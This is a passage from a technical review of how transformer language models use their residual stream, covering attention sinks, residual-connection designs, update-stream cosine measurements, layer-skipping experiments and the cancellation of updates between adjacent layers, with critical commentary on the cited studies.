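If the first of 1,000 tokens has a state of length 1,000 and the others have states of length 1, at least 99.9% of the total squared length lies along one direction, no matter where the other 999 states point. A compression valley measured over all positions may therefore reveal almost nothing about how the model represents the actual text.

To test the causes, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output at position 0 in Llama 3 8B. The state at position 0 then stayed at most twice as long as the others. The share of heads in the affected layers with an attention sink at position 0 fell from 85–100% to zero. Their entropy measure, which is low when few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02.

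The disappearance of the sinks is more informative than the low entropy, which the theorem already guarantees when one state is long enough. The heads receive a normalised copy of the state, so its length can't attract attention directly. Length probably matters because ordinary updates are far too short to change the direction of such a long state. Its normalised copy therefore stays almost constant through the middle layers, and heads can learn to recognise it.

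Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the network into three phases: broad mixing between tokens, compression, and refinement in roughly the last 15% of layers. In the models they studied, the first token's state falls from over 1,000 times the length of the other tokens' states to less than ten times during the last phase. This happens mostly because the other states grow. Their average length starts to rise at 40 to 60% of the network's depth and rises sharply near the end.

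The first token's long state can seriously distort an average of relative update sizes. Gahtan and colleagues found that this state peaks at about 310 times the usual length in Llama 3.1 8B and 11 times in Gemma 3 12B. Suppose that in a text of 1,024 tokens, one layer makes the first token's state 310 times longer, while every other token has a relative update size of 0.2. The first token's update must have a relative size of at least 309, which raises the average over all tokens from 0.2 to about 0.5 but barely changes the median.

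The same problem affects a vector averaged over all positions. If the other 1,023 states have equal length and are unrelated, their sum is about 32 times as long as one of them, so a first state of length 310 almost completely determines the direction of the average. Researchers can leave out position 0 or normalise each state before averaging. Leaving out position 0 may miss other unusual tokens, since *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that some models have other sinks that behave differently from the first-token sink.

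### Designs that change the sum

Some designs keep the residual sum but control the size of each update. *Peri-LN* (2025) studies normalising both the input and output of each sublayer. If the learned scale factors are equal, all updates have about the same length, as in the orthogonal-update baseline, and still shrink relative to the stream with depth. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces pre-norm's normalisation with a bounded function and proves that, under suitable settings, the final variance is lower than with LayerNorm Scaling.

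*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs in networks of up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Post-norm failed at 192 layers and above. LayerNorm Scaling and the *Peri-LN* arrangement got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256. DeepNet, designed for very deep transformers, improved with each increase in depth, but the paper's own method, which widens the stream, had the lowest loss at every depth. In earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, DeepNet's normalisation failed completely at 350 million parameters. They used the same learning rate for all methods at each model size, so their comparison may partly reflect how well that rate suited each design.

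#### Several streams

Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams for each token. Learned weights combine the streams into each layer's input, then distribute the layer's output among the streams and mix them with one another. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* says this wider path significantly improves pre-training because it has more room for separate histories of what earlier layers added.

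Unrestricted mixing can make the streams grow or shrink exponentially over many layers. The constrained variant, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, allows only mixing matrices with non-negative entries in which every row and every column sums to one. Such a matrix preserves the sum of the streams and can't increase their total squared length. The product of any number of these matrices has the same properties, so both limits on mixing hold at any depth, though the layers' outputs can still lengthen the streams.

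#### Attention over earlier layers

Another family of designs lets a layer choose among earlier outputs. These designs are meant to address what the Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi language models, calls dilution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that dilution refers to each layer's shrinking share of the growing sum. In the orthogonal-update baseline, each of 32 updates contributes 1/32 of the squared length, regardless of order.

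The Kimi Team's design, Attention Residuals, replaces the sum with a weighted average:

input to layer l = α_0 · h_0 + α_1 · Δ_1 + … + α_(l−1) · Δ_(l−1)

*Depth Memory* describes the weights as coming from the usual attention scoring, with one learned query per layer and normalised copies of the earlier outputs as keys. Each layer's query is the same for every token, but the outputs vary from token to token, so the weights do too.

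If the query is zero, all the weights are equal and the input is the ordinary sum divided by the number of terms. The layer's normalisation cancels that division, so the layer receives exactly the same input as a standard pre-norm layer, and any benefit has to come from unequal weights. According to *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), the query starts at zero, so training begins with the standard mixture and can depart from it.

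*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) extends the design with several independent softmaxes over the earlier outputs, without adding any parameters. The full design keeps every earlier output in memory. A block version uses less memory by adding up the outputs within groups of layers and choosing only among the group sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, tested groups of four transformer blocks in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Loss fell by about 0.017, which corresponds to a 1.7% drop in perplexity. Scores rose by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 4.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models still used plain addition inside each group, so these gains did not require separate access to every layer.

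In *Mixture-of-Depths Attention*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary stream and add a second route for information from earlier layers. Each attention head can attend to other positions at the current layer, as usual, and also to keys and values that earlier layers stored for the same position, with one softmax over both. They trained models with 700 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. At the larger size, the method lowered average perplexity by 0.2 across ten validation sets and raised average performance on ten tasks by 2.11%, while using 3.7% more computation. It also weakened attention sinks, perhaps because heads had more useful places to put their attention weight.

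### Whether better results reveal lost information

A sum can lose information. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as (1, 1) and (0, 0), so a later layer that receives only the sum can't recover which pair produced it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* makes the related point that layer 30 can't selectively retrieve what layer 3 added unless that content is still present after all the updates in between.

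An update's information can remain recoverable even as its share of the stream's length shrinks. In the orthogonal-update baseline, a layer can recover Δ_3 exactly from h_32 by reading along Δ_3's direction. Normalisation passes Δ_3 on at only 18% of the strength it would have alone, but larger weights can offset this. Recovery becomes difficult when other updates overlap with Δ_3, because the larger weights also amplify the overlapping content.

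Better results from Attention Residuals or Mixture-of-Depths Attention show that direct access to earlier layers throughout training helps a model, but not that an ordinary model had lost the same information. The new connections also give the training signal a shorter route to early layers and let each layer use its own mixture of inputs. Either change could improve results even if the ordinary stream preserved everything. A more direct test would measure how accurately what particular early layers wrote can be recovered from the late states of an ordinary trained model.

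Ye and colleagues avoided the problem of retraining by leaving the models' weights unchanged. They fed back to early layers either a full deep state or only its difference from an earlier state, with both scaled to the same length. The full state lowered perplexity by 3.5 to 3.8%, and the difference lowered it by 5.1 to 7.8%. Part of this advantage may come from the scaling, since a full state uses some of its fixed length to repeat what the earlier layer already has. The experiment can't show whether early content disappears as the stream passes through later layers, because it gives early layers access to later results, which no ordinary stream could provide.

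It is also uncertain how widely the gains hold. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reimplemented Attention Residuals along with other published transformer changes and found that most did not transfer at 1 to 3 billion parameters.

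## How updates relate to the stream in the first and second half of the network

In many language models, the updates in much of the first half of the network point partly against the stream, while those in the second half point partly along it. Csordás and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They also found that late updates are relatively small and that skipping a late layer barely changes what other layers compute. From this they concluded that the second half mostly makes small adjustments to a prediction. If the updates were unrelated to the stream, their cosines with it would be near zero at every depth, so addition alone can't explain the change from negative to positive cosines.

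### Reading the cosine between an update and the state

cos(Δ_l, h_(l−1)) compares a layer's update with the state it is added to. Csordás and colleagues also compute the cosine separately for attention and the MLP, comparing attention's output with the incoming state and the MLP's output with that state plus attention's output. As in the toy stream, a value near zero represents writing something new, a positive value represents strengthening what is already there, and a negative value represents erasing it.

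Comparing an update with the state after the layer, h_l, would make new content look like strengthening of existing content, because h_l already contains the update. For example, an update at right angles to h_(l−1) and 30% as long has a cosine of 0.29 with h_l.

If an update has cosine c with the state, a fraction c² of its squared length lies along the state. At c = −0.2 this is 4%, so a layer that counts as erasing can still write almost entirely at right angles to the stream. An erasing layer also may not shorten the stream. By the length formula in the previous section, an update with relative size r shortens the state only if c is below −r/2, or −0.15 for r = 0.3. The stream can therefore keep growing through a long run of erasing layers.

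Csordás and colleagues state two limits. One is the mixed update, which layer 2 of the toy stream illustrated. The other is superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Suppose the state holds one feature along (1, 0) and a layer writes a new feature along (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the update and the state is 0.6, so the update looks like strengthening even though the feature is new.

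A cosine of zero doesn't guarantee new content either. If the state is (1, 1) and the update is (0.5, −0.5), the cosine is zero, but the layer only strengthens one existing feature and weakens another by the same amount.

In many transformers, the states of all tokens share a large common part, which also makes the cosine harder to interpret. An update along this common part has a positive cosine with the state for every text, regardless of what the layer does with the features that distinguish one text from another. Subtracting the average state before computing the cosine would help separate these two effects, but the standard formula uses the raw state.

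### Where the sign changes

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their main analyses on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using only ten randomly chosen problems from GSM8K. They repeated many of the measurements on the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3.

In Llama 3.1 70B, cosines between updates and the stream start near zero, which the paper interprets as layers gathering context from neighbouring tokens. The cosines are then mostly positive for a stretch and largely negative for the rest of the first half, before switching sharply to positive around the middle. The drop in relative update size mentioned in the previous section occurs at about the same place, after a fairly steady first half. This drop is strongest for attention, and relative update size rises again in the last few layers.

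Relative update size would also fall under the orthogonal-update baseline, but gradually, from about 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50. In the trained network it instead stays steady through the first half and then drops sharply, so something about the trained layers changes near the middle.

The pattern is less uniform across the Qwen 3 models. Relative update size declines less than in Llama, especially in the 14B model. In the 32B model, the late layers contribute more than the early ones.

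In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) averaged the cosines for whole layers, attention and MLPs, and recorded the depth at which this average changed from negative to positive. In Qwen 2.5 models and versions trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, this depth was between 43% and 75% of the way through the network, and mostly above 60%. It showed no clear trend with model size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so a deeper model has more layers both before and after the sign change.

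They also recorded when the prediction began to resemble the final one. For this they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state. One marker was the layer where the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fell below half its maximum. The other was the layer where the overlap between the five likeliest tokens and the final five exceeded 0.3. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models gave these values as fractions of total depth:

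| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Csordás and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 70B the logit-lens predictions start to approach the final answer where the cosines change sign. In the table, both logit-lens markers come later than the sign change, by 7% to 27% of the network's depth. The thresholds are arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens markers are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model on GSM8K, the KL marker is at 7% of depth. Even so, these numbers don't support the idea that every measure changes at the same depth.

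*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) is the widest repetition, measuring update sizes and cosines in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of them, as in the earlier work, relative update size fell in later layers and updates pointed increasingly along the stream. The main exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1, where the cosine trend appeared to run the other way. The paper describes middle-layer updates as nearly orthogonal to the stream, so its results support late strengthening more than an earlier phase of erasing.

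#### A check against the weights

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined the weights of MLP neurons in 12 models. Neurons that strengthen what they detect were common in early and middle layers, while later layers tended toward neurons that remove it. This is roughly the opposite of the order one might expect in individual neurons if the signs meant erasing and strengthening.

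These models use gated neurons, each with two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, and one writing vector, w_out. For a normalised state x, the neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

to the stream. Swish is a smooth function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero. If w_out points the same way as w_in, then w_in · x and w_out · x have the same sign. An active neuron of this kind therefore adds to the positive side of the update's dot product with the state. If w_out points the opposite way, the neuron adds to the negative side.

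In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons write substantially along or against a direction they read, and as many as half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons strengthen the direction that w_in detects when the gate is open. They should therefore raise the cosine similarity between updates and the stream in the early-middle layers, but Csordás and colleagues found mostly negative cosines through much of the first half of the network.

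Both results can be correct, because attention also contributes to the update, a count of neurons ignores how strongly each one responds to real text, and the reading and writing vectors are rarely close to parallel. But the mismatch makes it unsafe to infer from a negative cosine that a layer's neurons are removing the features they detect. The order in which the kinds of neurons appear across layers also depends on the architecture. Gerstner and Schütze note that earlier work on GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, found feature-removing neurons mostly in early layers.

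### What changes when a layer is missing

A cosine describes an update without showing whether any later layer depends on it. Csordás and colleagues therefore ran each prompt twice, the second time skipping a layer s by setting h_s = h_(s−1). If Δ′_l is the update of a later layer l in the second run, the effect of the skip on that layer is

‖Δ_l − Δ′_l‖ / ‖Δ_l‖

A value of 0 means that layer l's update did not change, and a value of 1 means that the change had the same norm as the original update. The measure is the maximum over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases that need a deep computation.

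Taking the maximum makes low values more convincing, since even the largest effect in the sample was small, but high values are less informative because a single token can produce them. Ten school mathematics problems cover very little of what a language model does, so a rare use of late layers could easily be missing from the sample.

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later updates considerably, much more than skipping one in the second half did. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for the prediction at the current token. The late layers seem to do separate work that goes fairly directly into the output.

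This fits the accumulation account at least as well as refinement. If late layers were correcting a shared estimate, the layers after a missing one should change their updates to partly compensate for it. A small response could still be consistent with refinement if many layers shared the correction, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

Skipping late layers has a weak effect partly because their updates are small, as in the image networks described earlier. Removing an update at right angles to the state turns the state by about 17 degrees if the update is 30% as long as the state, but by only about 6 degrees if it is 10% as long. The skipping test and the size measurement are therefore not independent evidence. Dividing each effect by the length of the removed update would show whether late layers have unusually little influence for the size of their updates.

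#### Effects on later tokens

In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured changes only at later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on these tokens, apart from some special layers near the top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping early layers did. If late layers computed intermediate results that later tokens could reuse, skipping them should have had a larger effect.

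Some decline is unavoidable. Attention in layer l reads the states after layer l − 1, so later positions never read the last layer's output at earlier positions, and skipping that layer at earlier positions can't affect later ones. But a layer just past the middle of an 80-layer network still has almost 40 attention steps above it, so this limit doesn't explain why the effect is already so weak there.

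The same test gives similar results in other models. Hu and colleagues found the decline at all four sizes of Qwen 2.5. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) adapted the test to protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins. Some of these models fill in hidden positions and have no fixed reading order, so for them the paper measured the effect on hidden positions where the layer had not been skipped. Skipping early layers usually caused larger changes than skipping late ones, and in a model with 15 billion parameters many layers in the second half had little effect on later layers. The pattern was less clear in ESM3, where skipping layers in the first half also tended to cause fairly small changes.

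In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly affect one another's work on later tokens. The model starts to combine information from earlier positions only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moves most of it at once. Csordás and colleagues describe the early layers as accumulating information in the stream for late layers to use. This is close to the purest form of the accumulation account, but only in the first half of the network and in only one model.

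A third version of the test measures direct connections by removing a layer's update from the input of one later layer at a time, without passing the resulting change further up the network. Most pairs of layers showed little direct effect on later tokens. The few strong connections sometimes linked layers far apart, as expected from mechanisms such as induction heads. The average influence can therefore be low even when a few connections matter a great deal.

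### Whether harder problems use more layers

A problem with several steps might need more layers, since a layer can use an intermediate result only if an earlier layer produced it. Csordás and colleagues tested for this with a method they call residual erasure. They replaced one token's state at one layer with an average over many GSM8K examples, which removes most of what was specific to that token. The change in the answer shows how deep into the network the answer still depends on that token's state.

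In a simple arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and very little afterwards. If the model had worked through the steps one after another, the numbers for the later steps should have stayed important longer. The results for a question that required two linked facts were less clear, but again showed no useful computation in the second half. However, the test can miss later computation, because once attention has copied a number to the final position, erasing the original has no effect, even if the model is still computing with it there.

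They then tried a larger comparison with a depth score. If e_l is the importance of layer l for later tokens, the score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

They computed the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions at each number of steps in MQuAKE, where answering requires a chain of facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent increase from everyday text completion to school mathematics to competition problems. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning also showed no greater effective depth than the models they came from, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing out more steps.

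Curth and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were too loose to detect a difference, because MATH levels reflect how hard a problem is for people and the earlier studies averaged over many answer tokens. Their own test used short family stories with an exact number of steps, with 100 stories for each length from two to ten steps. In one two-step story, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single word.

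In the smaller pretrained models, the logit lens began to show the right answer at about the same layer for all story lengths. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it did so several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Csordás and colleagues had found no difference by difficulty in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result depends on the choice of task or measure.

The second measurement was causal patching. Curth and colleagues changed one relation word in a story so that the model's answer changed, then copied a single state from the original run into the altered run. If the original answer came back, that state held the information that decided it. Repeating this at every layer and position shows when the information leaves the relation word and when it reaches the final token. They used up to 30 stories per setting.

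In longer stories, information generally left the original word at an earlier layer. With simple stories about siblings, it also reached the final token earlier when the story was longer, but this did not happen with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues interpret the results to mean that models use more layers to combine information when the chain of relations is longer.

The depth score was not designed to detect an earlier start. If a model uses extra early layers for a hard problem, its average layer number may stay the same or even fall. The findings of Csordás and colleagues and of Curth and colleagues are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because harder problems may use more layers without increasing the average depth. Story length is another possible explanation, since each additional step also adds a sentence and the model may simply be responding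 to the longer text.

Curth and colleagues repeated the update measurements at each difficulty level. In pretrained models, the differences were small and inconsistent between model families. After training on the family stories, almost all GPT-2 and Pythia models had markedly lower cosines between update and state on harder stories than on easier ones, which suggests that the layers were adding more new content.

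When this training changed all the weights, the answer also became readable in later layers for harder stories. However, these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When only small additions to the attention weights were trained, the models handled longer stories and their use of depth changed less. They also largely kept their language ability, though some small Pythia models did not.

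Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that models with 244 million parameters, trained from scratch on arithmetic, used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. They had not found this in large pretrained models. The transformer architecture therefore does not force models to use depth in a fixed way. Large pretrained models may have few layers free for long calculations because they learn to predict all kinds of text.

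### Whether a deeper model computes anything new

Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 openly available base models, those with more layers tended to perform better on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. The extra layers could perform new kinds of computation or carry out the same computation in smaller steps.

They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's state on the same text. This took more than 1,300 maps and 80 days of GPU time. They measured the error as the length of the difference between the predicted and actual states, divided by the length of the actual state.

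Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. For example, a layer a quarter of the way through the small model matched one about a quarter of the way through the large model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is probably a stretched-out version of the smaller one. This is also what the structured-process account predicts, in which extra layers act as shorter steps along a similar path.

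They compared only one pair of models, both from the same developer. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, provide broader support with 24 models from five developers. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten other texts whose last-token states were closest by cosine similarity, then counted how many of these neighbours two layers shared. For one example text, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten, while layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. Every pair of models they compared showed a statistically significant diagonal pattern, in which layers at similar depths shared more neighbours.

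The models do share an order, but this falls well short of showing that the deeper model computes nothing new. All these models begin with information about the current token and end with a prediction of the next one. Two models that move gradually between those endpoints would tend to match by relative depth, even if one computed more along the way. A linear map can also predict most of a large state vector while missing a small but important component. A useful test would measure the part of the deeper model's states that no layer of the shallow model predicts, then check whether removing it harms the deeper model's answers.

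### Splitting each step into a predictable part and a remainder

Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, takes a different approach and asks how much of a layer's effect on a token one can predict from that token's own state. He writes the next state as

h_(l+1) = T(h_l) + e

where T looks at one token at a time and e is whatever T fails to predict. The remainder can include information that arrived from other tokens, but also anything about the token itself that T is too simple to capture.

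For each state, the fitting procedure is as follows:

1. Find the 64 most similar states at the same layer, by cosine similarity.
2. Fit a linear map that takes these 64 states as closely as possible to their next states.
3. Limit the map to rank 64, which means that its outputs can vary in at most 64 independent directions.
4. Apply the map to the original state and compare the result with the actual next state.

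Yoo tested DistilGPT2, four Pythia models and two Mamba models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. Mamba models pass information between positions through a running memory instead of attention. The predicted change, T(h_l) − h_l, pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the actual update, while the remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the update. He concludes that most of an update is a routine adjustment of the token's own state and that the important computation is concentrated in the remainder.

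The fitting method makes the remainder hard to interpret. The states have at least 512 dimensions, so 64 neighbours leave most directions undetermined. The usual least-squares solution fits those neighbours exactly and sends to zero any part of the state outside their span. Its rank is already at most 64, so step 3 changes nothing. But a transformer layer copies its whole input forward through the skip connection, so some of the remainder may be old content that the fitted map dropped rather than something the layer computed.

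In one comparison, the average error was 41% of the next state's length, which is hard to reconcile with a cosine of 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes. If the error were at right angles to the predicted change, that change would have to be about twice as long as the state to give this cosine. Updates in most layers are far shorter, so the two findings probably describe different layers or tokens.

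#### Whether larger errors should cause larger output changes

To test whether the remainder matters, Yoo replaced the actual next state with T(h_l), ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. He then computed the Spearman correlation between the size of the error and the change in the output. This correlation compares rankings and is 1 if a larger error always goes with a larger change. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models, and was 0.61 and 0.87 in the two Mamba models and only 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

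These correlations are not very surprising, because the replacement moves the state by exactly the length of the error, and moving a state further usually changes the output more, whatever the direction. To support a special role for the remainder, Yoo would need to show that it changes the output more than a random vector of the same length does, but reports no such comparison.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) show how much that control matters in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They studied the errors of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's state from a limited number of learned directions. When they moved states in the middle of GPT-2 small along these error directions, the output changed little at first, then more and more as the distance grew.

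In earlier work, the autoencoder errors had changed the output much more than random vectors of equal length, which was puzzling. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this for random vectors spread evenly over all directions. But real states vary much more in some directions than in others. When Lee and Heimersheim drew random vectors with the same uneven spread, most of the difference disappeared, though the result varied by layer. Comparing the remainder in Yoo's experiment with evenly spread random vectors could make it look special for the same reason.

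One result in his data does suggest that more than length matters. Among the transitions that were hardest to predict, linear maps had an average error of 0.62 and a KL divergence of 0.0075. Small neural networks had an only slightly lower error, 0.57, but their KL divergence was 0.0025, so the output changed by a third as much. The two methods must therefore have missed different parts of the next state. In this group, the correlation between the size of the linear maps' errors and their effect on the output was also just 0.06.

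## Adjacent layers that partly undo each other

In many language models, each layer removes part of what the previous layer added. Patrawala and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found this by comparing updates with one another instead of with the stream. The effect they measured is therefore narrower than the erasing in the first half of the network, where updates point against the stream as a whole.

For each token, they computed the cosine between the updates of every pair of layers. They then averaged over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

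M_ij = average over tokens of cos(Δ_i, Δ_j)

Updates from neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, typically between −0.3 and −0.15, with a low of −0.4. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed partly the same way. Neighbouring updates opposed each other most strongly in the first two thirds of the layers.

Adjacent layers partly undid each other in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen 2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off part of each output, prevents the effect in those two. They did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout, so another difference between the families could be responsible.

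The distribution of cosines for individual tokens and layer pairs has a large peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip around −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues therefore count any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. But this distribution combines all layers, so the smaller peak may come mainly from late layers, where the effect is weak.

### How much a cosine of −0.2 removes

Suppose each update has a lasting part p_l and a temporary part t_l, which the next layer deletes:

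Δ_l = p_l + t_l − t_(l−1)

Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to one another and that their lengths, p and t, are the same in every layer. The only part that Δ_l and Δ_(l+1) share is t_l, with opposite signs, so their cosine is

cos(Δ_l, Δ_(l+1)) = −t² / (p² + 2t²)

Updates two or more layers apart share no content, so their cosine is zero. When adjacent updates have a cosine of −0.2, three fifths of each update's squared length is lasting content, one fifth is new temporary content, and one fifth deletes the previous layer's temporary content. A quarter of what a layer newly writes therefore disappears one layer later. This share rises to two thirds at a cosine of −0.4, and at −0.5 each layer replaces everything the previous one wrote.

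This model reproduces the negative cosines between neighbouring updates and their absence at larger lags. It also shows that most new content can survive even where the cosines are too negative to fit the accumulation account. The negative cosines fit less well with a smooth path through the layers, where neighbouring updates would be nearly parallel.

### Two chance models

If updates pointed in random directions, a cosine of −0.1 in Llama 3.1 8B would be about six standard deviations below zero.

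Real updates are less evenly spread across directions. In the layers with the strongest effect, 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the updates' variance. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared each layer's update at one token with the next layer's update at a different token. The cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean and −0.2 about six.

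The opposition between adjacent layers depends on the token. If one layer always added a fixed vector and the next always subtracted it, updates from different tokens would oppose each other too, but their average cosine is almost zero.

Ruling out either chance model does not show that the first update causes the second. Both models assume that the layers are independent, which is false in any transformer because layer l + 1 reads a state that contains Δ_l. The second layer may be reacting to Δ_l, or both layers may be reacting in opposite ways to something already in the stream.

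### Training, tokens and context

To see when the opposition develops, Patrawala and colleagues examined seven training checkpoints from each of three models, OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, it had begun to appear in the middle layers, and then it strengthened and spread. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce it, and neither does the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The checkpoint test used only about 500 tokens of text about programming, though Patrawala and colleagues report that more text made little difference.

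Patrawala and colleagues then counted corrections by type of token across 79,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 100 writing requests. Numbers, punctuation and line breaks tended to have more corrections than ordinary English words. A line break averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". They suggest that tokens get more corrections when their meaning depends more on context. For example, a digit's value depends on the digits around it.

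Some of the most striking entries are weaker evidence than they look. "Jul" averaged 14 corrections and "Today" 13, but both occurred exactly 100 times with a standard error of zero. Both probably come from an identical header at the start of all 100 documents, so each average reflects a single context repeated 100 times. The beginning-of-text token had no corrections. Patrawala and colleagues attribute this to its lack of context, but many models also develop a state vector with an extremely large norm at that position, which could affect the updates too.

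Across 2,000 long WikiText documents, the number of corrections per token rose by about one for every additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text. This is consistent with the context explanation, but an effect of position itself would produce the same pattern.

Attention outputs in different layers tend to point partly in the same direction. MLP outputs point against the previous layer's MLP output and against attention outputs from the same and earlier layers. Attention outputs also point against earlier MLP outputs. Most of the removal of earlier outputs therefore seems to come from the MLPs, which may use information that attention has brought in from other tokens.

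### Changing the earlier update

To test whether the second layer reacts to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed the amount of Δ_l in the input to layer l + 1:

h_(l−1) + (1 + α) · Δ_l

At α = 0 the input is unchanged, at α = −1 the earlier update is missing, and at α = 1 it is doubled. They then measured the cosine between the original Δ_l and the new output of layer l + 1. The cosine became more negative almost linearly as α increased, for sample tokens in all the layers where the opposition occurs. Above α = 2, where the input contains more than three times the original update, the response began to weaken.

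This is much stronger evidence than the comparison with chance models, because only the amount of Δ_l changed. The second layer reacts to what the first one wrote, either directly or through its effect on normalisation.

When the earlier update was missing, the cosine became positive, most strongly in earlier layers, meaning that the next layer wrote some of the missing content itself. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such an input never occurs in normal use and that a separate repair mechanism might be responsible. The change of sign still helps compare explanations, because a layer that only deletes would have nothing to delete when the earlier update is missing.

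### Which directions the next layer cancels

The second of two adjacent layers could weaken all of the first layer's update by the same proportion, or cancel some parts and leave others. Patrawala and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with J, the Jacobian of the second layer's update, which excludes the skip connection's identity matrix. For a small input change δ, the dot product δ · Jδ is negative if the layer opposes the change and positive if the layer reinforces it.

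Replacing J with the symmetric matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2 leaves this dot product unchanged. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. Adding one unit along an eigenvector changes the layer's update by λ units along that direction. The layer cancels the addition along that direction if λ = −1, leaves it alone if λ = 0, and reinforces it if λ is positive.

In 50 cases with a correction, the eigenvalues for the fifty eigenvectors along which Δ_l had its largest components clustered around −1 and +0.5. In 50 cases without a correction, they clustered around 0. When there is a correction, the next layer therefore seems to cancel some parts of the earlier update almost completely and strengthen others.

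The fifty selected directions account for a little over 15% of the update's squared length, which leaves most of the update unexamined. The fifty largest components of a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would account for about 10%, so the selected directions are not especially characteristic of the update.

An eigenvalue of −1 also doesn't guarantee that content disappears. Suppose that an input change of (1, 0) changes the update by (−1, 3), and an input change of (0, 1) changes it by (−3, −1). The symmetric matrix then has eigenvalue −1 in every direction. But after the layer, the change of (1, 0) has become (0, 3), which points in a different direction and is three times as long. A layer that seems to delete content could therefore be rewriting it in a different form.

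### Rejection, clearing or overshoot

Patrawala and colleagues propose an explanation they call "propose-and-reject". One layer writes several candidate features, and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next layer would keep only "million". The explanation fits the selective cancellation and the higher counts for numbers, but they say they did not test it.

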